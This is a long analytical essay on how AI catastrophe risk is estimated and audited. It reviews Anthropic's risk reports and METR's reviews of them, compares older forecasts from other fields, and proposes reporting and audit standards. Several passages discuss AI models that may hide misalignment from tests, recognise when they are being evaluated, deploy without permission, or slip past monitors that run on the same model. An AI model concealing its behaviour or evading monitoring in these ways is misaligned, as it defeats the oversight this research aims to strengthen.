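To address what the table leaves out, Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways are sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

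Most of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If that is true, the absence of alarming behaviour in tests is good evidence that the models are safe. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the tests would detect nine in ten such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would detect only two in ten, the chance is still about 8%. All three rows of the table rely partly on this claim, so an error in it would affect all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at concealment than it believes, and that many of the other claims would then fail.

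Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company chose "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic later said the incidents had made it less certain. The adjustment was reasonable, but it came from a general judgement about surprises rather than from any step in the formula.

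Neither rating has a strict definition. The February report does quantify the harm, since it focuses on sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance is otherwise 5%, and sabotage on this scale has a 1% chance of happening, the possibility of sabotage adds one chance in 4,000 of a catastrophe. If sabotage has a 0.1% chance, it adds one in 40,000. Anthropic could call either risk low, and no outcome would prove the rating wrong.

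A company's risk estimate also depends on its assumptions about other developers. In February, Anthropic distinguished between marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to that from other developers, and absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that it adds little risk, because the danger would remain if it closed down.

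### METR's reviews

Anthropic has had the evaluation group METR review several of these reports. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examines the August argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

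The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

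This disagreement about reasons affects how long the conclusion holds. Safety that comes from good goals learned in training may carry over to a more capable model trained the same way. But if models are safe because they cannot yet do enough damage, every improvement weakens the argument, and one model's rating is a poor guide to the risk of the next.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

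The reviewers would have been less confident in March if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without one is good evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence about rare ones, as with the early record of nuclear reactors. Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than anything Anthropic had released by July 2026, will have no public record because the company planned to use it only internally.

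METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, where the fear is that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can control it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey behind the rating. METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but did not think the evidence established it.

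Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company said it had not reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected from future models rather than progress it had observed.

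Because the threshold included a number, the two sides had something definite to disagree about, which the word "low" would not have given them.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR had more information than Anthropic's other readers. For its review of Opus 4.6, METR received five passages that the company had removed from the public version. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that were missing from the public version of the August report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

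Anthropic redacted much more from a study of how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because details of how to speed up AI research could increase the very risk under review. It also suits a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have reached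 different conclusions. The Lewis committee's criticism of the 1975 reactor study was easier to check, because anyone could repeat the calculation about control rods.

Anthropic appears not to have answered the October review directly, but it has changed the terms for reviewers. It had the right to veto that review or remove parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, though it can still redact confidential information, as it did in November.

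Access to a company's systems can expose mistakes that the company has not noticed. The February report listed automatic filters among the safeguards against users who seek help with biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". A reviewer who had only the February report could have found its reasoning sound, because the error was in the assumption that the filters were running.

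In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside review can work properly yet. Auditors need claims they can verify, but companies do not make structured, standard claims about the chance of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that chance, and a model that does well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to pass the test. She argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. Her objection applies to METR as well as to Anthropic, because METR's agreement that the risk is low is also a judgement without a number.

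### Other companies and legal requirements

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Because METR applied the same questions to all four companies, the results are easier to compare than four reports in which each company chooses its own definition of "low" risk.

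The law does not necessarily require exact risk estimates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets specific thresholds for how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophic risk, but not for how probable it must be. Anthropic addresses these thresholds in separate compliance documents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may give the estimates in words.

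## Where the estimates held up and where they failed

Nobody can yet compare a company's "low" rating for AI risk with an outcome, but some of the older estimates can be compared. The table lists nine headline estimates from the seven cases. In the "Check" column, "events" means that people can count what happened, "later estimate" means that the real toll has itself been estimated, and "audit" means that outsiders can examine only the data and reasoning.

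| Estimate | Horizon | Method | Headline number | Published range | Later evidence | Check | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine, 1968 | About 10 years | Comparison of population and food trends | Hundreds of millions of deaths | None | About 3 million famine deaths in the 1970s | Events | Food supply grew faster than expected |
| Collapse, 1972 | About 100 years | Simulation of the world economy | Sudden decline within a century | None, but several scenarios | Data fit futures with and without collapse | Events, but not yet | Not yet known |
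| Reactor accidents, 1975 | No end date | Event trees and fault trees | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Factor of 5 either way | One melt in about 5,200 American reactor-years | Events (weak evidence) and audit | Shared causes of failure |
| Tobacco, 1994 | About 40 years | Smoking patterns and lung cancer deaths | 10 million deaths a year | None | 6.2 million in 2021 | Later estimate | Deaths grew more slowly than expected |
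| Variant CJD, 2000 | Several decades | Back-calculation from deaths | Up to 136,000 cases | 63 to 136,000 | 178 deaths | Events | Unknown incubation period |
| Climate costs, Stern, 2006 | Beyond 2200 | Simulation and discounting | 5 to 20% of consumption, forever | 2.7 to 32.6% for one version | None that could settle it | Audit | Weight given to distant losses |
| Drug resistance, 2014 | 36 years | Infections × assumed resistance × death rate | 10 million deaths a year | None | Forecast of 1.91 million for 2050 | Later estimate | Assumed jumps in infections and resistance |
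| AI catastrophe, 2023 | No end date | Survey of researchers | 5% (median) | None, but answers varied widely | None | Audit | Not known; answers depend on wording |
| Climate costs, Potsdam, 2024 | About 25 years | Statistics of regional growth | Incomes 19% lower | 11 to 29% | Retracted; authors' revision gives 17% | Audit | Faulty data and correlated regions |

Only the famine, variant CJD and reactor estimates can be scored against events today, and for reactors the evidence is weak.

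### What made a difference

A measured baseline helps less than one might expect. The tobacco projection, which started from recorded deaths, came closer than the drug-resistance one, which for most countries started from borrowed infection rates. But projections for variant CJD ranged from dozens of cases to more than a hundred thousand, even though doctors counted nearly every death. The baseline also matters less in longer forecasts. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an American review of population forecasts, found that wrong starting populations explained at least 60% of the bias in five-year forecasts but only about 10% in thirty-year ones.

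A stable mechanism matters more over long periods, if someone has measured it. Researchers had measured how dangerous smoking was. The biology of variant CJD was presumably just as stable, but its key quantities were still unknown in 2000.

A long lag between cause and harm can make forecasting easier, as it did with tobacco, where surveys could count the people who already smoked. Variant CJD is again the exception, because the lag made forecasting harder when nobody could count the people already infected.

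A range lets readers see when an estimate has failed, if it is narrow enough to rule out some outcomes. The variant CJD range of 2000 was so wide that almost any outcome would have fallen within it, while reviewers found the reactor and Potsdam ranges too narrow. Including a range does not make an estimate more accurate, however. The tobacco projection had no range, yet it was closer to later figures than many estimates that had one.

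Researchers used yearly data to correct the variant CJD projections within about two years, once deaths began to decline. More data did not help Garske and Ghani in 2010, because they added genetic types in which almost no cases had occurred, and there was little data to correct that part of their model. They expected the epidemic to peak at around 11 cases a year, with an interval of 1 to 65, but Britain has had no cases since 2016.

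Yearly data on drug resistance are still sparse. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48% of countries sent no data to the World Health Organization's surveillance system in 2023. About half of those that did report lacked the systems to produce reliable data, so only about a quarter of countries supplied figures that could be used to correct a projection.

Unlike the others, the tobacco researchers could observe the cause long before the harm, and they had measured how much harm it does.

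### Systematic studies of long-range forecasts

Nine famous estimates are a poor sample, and larger samples are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vaguely worded to score. This is partly why a study of long-range forecasts that the grant-maker commissioned was hard to learn from. Temperature and population forecasts are exceptions, because forecasters published numbers for particular years and others later measured the same quantities.

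*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with the warming measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Ten agreed with the measurements within the margin of error, four projected too much warming and three too little. The projections' average skill score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The typical error was therefore about a third of the actual warming.

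Many of the misses came from wrong assumptions about emissions. The team therefore ran a second test, which compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The middle scenario of a 1988 NASA study overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because its forcing grew 27% too fast. The scenario's skill score rose from 0.48 on the first test to 0.79 on the second.

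Some early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s overstated the pace of warming by leaving out the time the oceans take to warm, but this error was offset to some degree because they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. One 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but 0.41 once the team allowed for forcing. Recent projections also pass more easily, because a short record has a wide margin of error. Even so, the results of the test that allows for forcing are good evidence that most of the models had the physics roughly right.

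World population forecasts did even better. The National Research Council compared United Nations forecasts for the year 2000, made between 1958 and 1996, with an estimate of 6.06 billion. All were too high, but by only 1 to 7%, and the 1958 forecast was off by 3.6%. Most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years, so forecasters mainly have to predict births.

Population forecasts have larger errors for individual countries than for the world as a whole, where the errors cancel out. In ten sets of forecasts made between 1974 and 1992, the average error for a single country was 17% after thirty years. The starting figures could also be badly wrong. Nigeria's 1991 census lowered estimates of its population by almost 30%.

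Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found no error above 5% in the UN's world forecasts since 1968, although the National Research Council had found the 1968 forecast 7% too high. They compared the forecasts with different estimates of the actual population, which may explain the gap. Even a count of everyone alive is partly an estimate, since the UN revised its estimate of the 1950 population 17 times between 1951 and 1996.

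Small errors matter more when the question is whether a trend will reverse. The United Nations (2024) now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, only 6% fewer than it expected a decade earlier. Yet *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. A model can therefore predict size well and still be unreliable about turning points, such as the one *The Limits to Growth* tried to predict.

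### Expert forecasts over 25 years

Most estimates of AI catastrophe rely on judgement instead of physics or population records. The closest systematic test of such judgement is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

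The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Subject | Specialists | Others | Frequency of change within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 12% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 23% |

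Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-specialists did, but they had no such advantage on border changes. On both subjects, they beat a rule that gave every case the average frequency of change, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, two and a half times as fast for border changes as for proliferation.

This is evidence of long-range skill, but it does not transfer easily to catastrophes. Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, and all the new nuclear powers were India, Pakistan or North Korea, already obvious candidates. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, suggests that most questions may have been easy compared with those in other tournaments. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

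The study also shows that a good record can mislead. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, and would have scored worse if one had. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest estimate scores best, even if it understated the risk.

### Why temperature is easier to project than economic damage

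Temperature projections rest on physical laws that hold whatever people believe or do. Modellers can also compare the projections with several independent temperature records every year and separate errors in the modelled physics from errors in the assumed emissions. Economists can't test damage estimates this way.

Damage from warming also depends on many things that change, such as crops, air conditioning, trade and government. Economists usually infer the damage from how past economic growth varied with temperature, then apply that relationship to temperatures no modern economy has experienced.

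Better temperature projections would therefore do little to narrow damage estimates. Suppose warming is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 and the damage from a given amount of warming by a factor of 4. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the product is uncertain by a factor of 4.1. Perfect knowledge of future temperatures would reduce that only to 4.

### Whether headline estimates tend to be too high

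Compared with the best later figures, the famine, tobacco and drug-resistance estimates were all too high, as was the upper end of the variant CJD range. People may have reduced some of the harm by acting on warnings, but that does not explain most of these gaps.

Selection probably explains some of the pattern. Suppose ten unbiased teams estimate a death toll whose true value is 1 million. Their errors are independent and lognormal, and each team has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 2.7 million. If that estimate becomes the famous one, the public will see a number nearly three times the true toll.

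The same thing can happen within a study, when one alarming scenario out of several becomes the headline. De Kraker and colleagues observed that people often repeated the figure of 10 million deaths from drug resistance without its caveats. It is hard to measure how common such selection is, because estimates that attract no attention are hard to find.

The tobacco and drug-resistance cases suggest that forecasters may underestimate how far people will adapt, for example by quitting smoking or improving hospital care. Later studies of both, such as *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated more deaths at the start than the original forecasts had, but found or forecast much slower growth. Population forecasts similarly underestimated how fast birth rates would fall in several countries. But temperature projections showed no systematic bias, although most assumed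 too much carbon dioxide.

Leaving out harms that are hard to count lowers estimates. The reactor study's best-known comparison omitted later deaths from cancer, most studies of climate damage omit tipping points, and the tobacco projections omitted second-hand smoke.

The table also cannot show how often people miss a disaster, because it includes only dangers that somebody warned about. In sub-Saharan Africa, twenty-year projections of life expectancy were almost five years too high, and the National Research Council lists HIV/AIDS among the likely reasons. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, 310 forecasts gave less than a 50% chance to a border change that happened, while 59 gave more than 50% to one that didn't. The average forecast for border changes was also too low, most clearly over five years. Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress too.

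Overestimates can lead to unneeded precautions. Roberts and colleagues suggest that Britain could reconsider some of its precautions against variant CJD, such as single-use instruments for certain medical procedures. But the errors vary too much to justify cutting every alarming estimate by a standard amount. The tobacco projection looks about 1.5 times too high, the drug-resistance figure about five times and the famine forecast about sixty times, while the reactor estimate may have been too low.

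## How to build, state and audit an estimate of AI catastrophe

Health statistics, climate science and nuclear engineering have written rules for making and reporting estimates that outsiders find hard to check. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no such standard yet. Most of the existing rules would also work for AI, and the earlier cases show what happens without them.

### Building the estimate

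An estimate should start by defining the event so that any two people would count it the same way. The AI surveys defined catastrophe differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Some American states now define the size of the harm precisely. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also have given expert help with weapons such as biological ones, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. California uses the same threshold, while New York's is 100 people.

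Companies that used one of these definitions could compare their estimates. They would still have to state what period each estimate covers, because the law refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. They would also have to state which policies they assume. CDC's Ebola projection, for example, can't be interpreted without its condition that nobody would act.

An estimate should separate measured inputs from judgements. *Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) distinguishes between calculating a figure directly from data, adjusting data for known bias, and predicting a figure where there are no data. The World Health Organization's old statistical yearbook printed doubtful figures in italics and left blanks where it had no acceptable figure. The organization's modern reports have few blanks, and many of their figures come from models with little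 data behind them. The figure of 10 million deaths from drug resistance combined European infection counts with an assumed jump in resistance, and readers could not tell from the number which input was measured and which was assumed. An AI estimate could label every input "measured", "adjusted" or "judged", and all six of Carlsmith's probabilities would be "judged".

The analyst should also model shared causes of failure. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 calls for reactor risk assessments to include common-cause failures and human errors. For AI, an obvious shared cause is the use of the same model in a system and its monitor. The guide also calls for changing key assumptions both one at a time and in logical combinations, since two changes together can matter more than either alone.

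Finally, readers need to see which inputs drive the result. Because outsiders had the data, they discovered how much the Potsdam climate researchers' result depended on Uzbekistan, which the researchers could have discovered before publication. The NRC guide calls for documentation that lets others easily reproduce the results. Under GATHER, the 18-item guidelines for health estimates, authors should supply their input data and explain how to obtain their code. *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER* (Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem GATHER was meant to solve, that users often could not see how an estimate had been made or repeat it.

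An estimate that satisfies every item on a checklist may still be unsound. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* warns that following GATHER does not show that an estimate is good, only that readers have the information they need to judge it. In the NRC's *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), an advisory committee similarly rejected the idea that staff should accept a reactor assessment simply because it meets the standard. People still tend to turn checklists into grades. *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* adapted GATHER's items into a three-level quality score based on completeness and transparency. Readers could easily mistake a high score for evidence of accuracy.

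### Stating the number

The range and the main condition belong in the same sentence as the number. "Deaths could reach 10 million a year if infections double and resistance rises by 40 percentage points" is clumsy, but anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes the condition. The author should also say whether the result is a scenario or a forecast, so that journalists do not have to guess.

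AbouZahr and colleagues concluded that ranges may be of limited use in policy discussions, where officials have to decide what to do. An author can make a range more useful by saying whether the decision depends on which value in it is correct. If a safeguard is worth adopting even at the bottom of the range, officials do not need a more precise estimate to decide.

Each estimate also needs a dated record of revisions that distinguishes the effects of new data, new methods and real changes in the world. Under GATHER, authors who update an estimate should explain why it changed. Without that explanation, readers may see a trend that isn't there, as happened when the CDC changed how it counted drug-resistant infections.

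### How readers understand "likely" and "low"

Many organisations prefer words to numbers. IPCC guidance (2010) gives climate scientists a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means a probability of 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%. They rate their confidence separately, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. A separate confidence rating would suit estimates of AI risk well, because a forecaster could put a risk at 0.3% a year and add that confidence in the figure is low.

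The same words mean different things elsewhere. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "very likely" means 90–95% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and "likely" means 60–90% at NATO.

Readers often ignore the official meanings of probability terms. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues in which people's readings of the IPCC's terms often differed from its conversion table. Their readings tended to be too low for high probabilities and too high for low ones, and showing them the table helped only slightly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews suggesting that each person reads a word consistently but that readings differ widely between people. Other studies dispute that consistency, because context can change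 how someone reads the same word.

Experts also disagree about what words for probability mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some may consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. The word "low" in a company's report on AI catastrophe could be just as ambiguous. One reader may take it to mean a 5% chance and another a 0.01% chance.

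The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so yearly risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 200,000 would get the same label.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four formats for expressing probabilities in words on 924 people, using the American intelligence agencies' scale. People understood the words much closer to their intended meaning only when the numbers appeared in brackets beside them, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A company that wants to keep the word "low" could therefore write "low (less than 1 in 1,000 a year)".

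### Who should see what

Anyone should be able to reproduce the result from the published inputs. An auditor should also be able to reproduce the inputs from the company's raw records, which requires access that the public cannot have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit.

| Level | Basis | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
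| 1 | A few weeks' work, relying heavily on company statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months of gathering direct evidence | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Several teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

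In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best that existed and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet.

Reviewers have been getting more access. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR (2025) received the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. In its 2026 study of four companies, METR had more editorial independence and more direct access to non-public information than in previous outside evaluations.

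Some details should stay secret even from other researchers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible and for replication where feasible, but makes an exception for sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. An evaluator can withhold these questions and still publish how many there were, how the model scored and how the score affected the risk estimate.

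### What nuclear peer review adds

Independent review of a plant owner's risk assessment also lets the regulator's staff concentrate on key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of redoing the analysis, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*. Reviewers may not examine their own work, and they need experience doing such analysis, not just reviewing it.

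The reviewers also walk through the plant to check that the model describes the reactor as it was built. AI audits need an equivalent check. For example, a reviewer who sent test requests through each of Anthropic's channels might have found the gap in its bioweapons filters within a day.

New American laws require less than this. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit of whether they comply with the law and have adequate internal controls. California enacted two auditing laws in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they set criteria for verification organisations, require a register of auditors by 2029 and also define an audit in terms of compliance. A company could therefore pass with a badly mistaken risk estimate if it had followed its own procedures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade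 association, opposed the Californian laws because national and international standards were still developing. Separate state standards could make estimates harder to compare, but waiting for an international standard could take years.

OpenAI supported both Californian laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a more flexible practice, in which its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to complement internal ones. Without a legal requirement, this practice lets companies decide when outsiders assess their work.

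### Checking for withheld evidence

An auditor can test for missing evidence by drawing a random sample of a company's logs. The auditor, not the company, has to draw the sample. If 5% of the logs show a problem, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). If only 0.1% do, the auditor needs about 3,000 logs for the same chance.

Sampling fails if the company leaves records off the list the auditor samples from. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all the company's computing power, since a large unexplained amount could mean a hidden training run. They also recommend comparing public documents with private ones and protecting or even rewarding whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

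A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates its final passage gave auditors access to the unredacted originals of everything a company publishes under the law. The company could require auditors to read these on its premises without taking notes. The company also had to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allowed. A justification helps readers most if the company also states whether the redacted passage supports or weakens the conclusion.

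### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois partly addresses this by barring the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring payment that depends on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

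Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could distribute money collected from all developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Auditors would then depend less on any one company, but the industry would still be paying them. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend a particular funding model, although they would bar the audited company from paying for level 3 audits. A regulator that assigned auditors from an approved list would remove the worst incentive, even if companies still covered the cost.

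### Why waiting cannot validate the estimate

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and five years pass without a catastrophe.

| Yearly risk | Chance of five years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% |

The years so far without a catastrophe barely help distinguish between the lower two estimates. Someone who had thought them equally likely should now give the 0.1% estimate a 51% chance of being right. The evidence would favour it by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without a catastrophe. That calculation assumes a constant risk, but AI systems change every few months, so most of the record would come from systems that nobody uses any more.

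The analysts can learn much faster from events that happen more often. Suppose the first analyst's model implies eight serious incidents a year in which AI agents escape control without causing a catastrophe, and the second's implies two. If seven happen in the first year, that count favours the first model by about 40 to 1.

Other predictions that can be scored within a few years include when AI will pass a particular test, what share of deliberately planted faults a monitoring system will catch, and how much AI will improve beginners' results in a laboratory trial. Predictions can also be scored against incident reports to state governments, which are due within 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California. The analysts should choose questions on which their models disagree and record their answers in advance.

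Good scores on these questions would support only the parts of a model that the questions test. A model may predict incidents well and still be wrong about how often incidents become catastrophes, just as World3's fit to decades of growth was weak evidence of a coming collapse. Incident counts also depend on how honestly companies report them.

### Where the older cases transfer poorly

A reactor stays much the same for years, so a careful risk assessment remains useful after minor updates. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions change. Annual audits alone will often describe a model the company has already replaced.

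Outsiders could also check many of the older estimates against data that the original estimators did not control, such as death records or national accounts. But AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI.

A more fundamental limitation of the nuclear method is that engineers have no failure rates for deliberate misuse or deceptive AI, which are among the main dangers an AI estimate has to cover. The NRC's guide leaves sabotage and other malicious acts out of its analysis of human error, and mechanical failures, such as a broken valve, involve no deception.

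Finally, no one can ever score an estimate of human extinction against the outcome, because a forecaster who gave extinction no chance will look right whenever anyone is alive to check. Reviewers can only audit such an estimate and test its intermediate predictions.

### A model record

In an invented country, AI agents balance the electricity grid by switching lines and power stations on and off. The risk record has this headline: "If the agents keep their present powers, there is a 0.4% chance (90% interval 0.04–4%) that they will cause a blackout that kills at least 1,000 people in 2027–2031."

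| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A blackout that begins with an agent's command and kills at least 1,000 people |
| Type of estimate | Conditional forecast for 2027–2031 |
| Policy assumed | Agents act without human approval |
| Harmful commands (measured) | 4 a year, range 2–8; logs show 12 in three years |
| Monitor misses the command (adjusted) | 10%, range 3–30%; it missed 5 of 100 planted faults, and the analysts doubled this because it runs on the same model as the agents |
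| Operators fail to contain the fault (measured) | 10%, range 3–30%; they failed in 3 of 30 drills |
| Blackout kills at least 1,000 (judged) | 2%, range 0.4–10%; median of eight specialists |
| Sensitivity | 2% if the last input is 10%; 3.9% if the monitor misses every harmful command |
| Dissent | Two specialists put the last input at 25%, which gives 4.9%; one put it at 0.1%, which gives 0.02% |
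| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, and agents that hide their actions |
| Withheld | Details of weaknesses in the switching software; the auditor read them and found no effect on the inputs |
| Revise if | Logs show more than 8 harmful commands in a year, the agents get a new model or new powers, or a blackout lasts over 24 hours |
| Expires | 1 December 2027 |
| Previous version | June 2026: 0.2%; it treated failures of the monitor and the agents as independent |

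Multiplying the four inputs gives 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.08% a year, or 0.4% over five years. The inputs are uncertain by factors of about 2, 3, 3 and 5. If those errors are independent and lognormal, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 10.

The last input accounts for nearly half of that uncertainty, and it is the only one based purely on judgement. Asking more specialists would not help much if they all reasoned from the same few past blackouts. The analysts would learn more by studying how many people died in those blackouts and how long hospitals' backup power lasted.

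The limit is eight harmful commands because, if the true rate is four a year, there is only about a 2% chance of more than eight in one year. A higher count would therefore be good evidence that the estimate was wrong or that the rate has changed.
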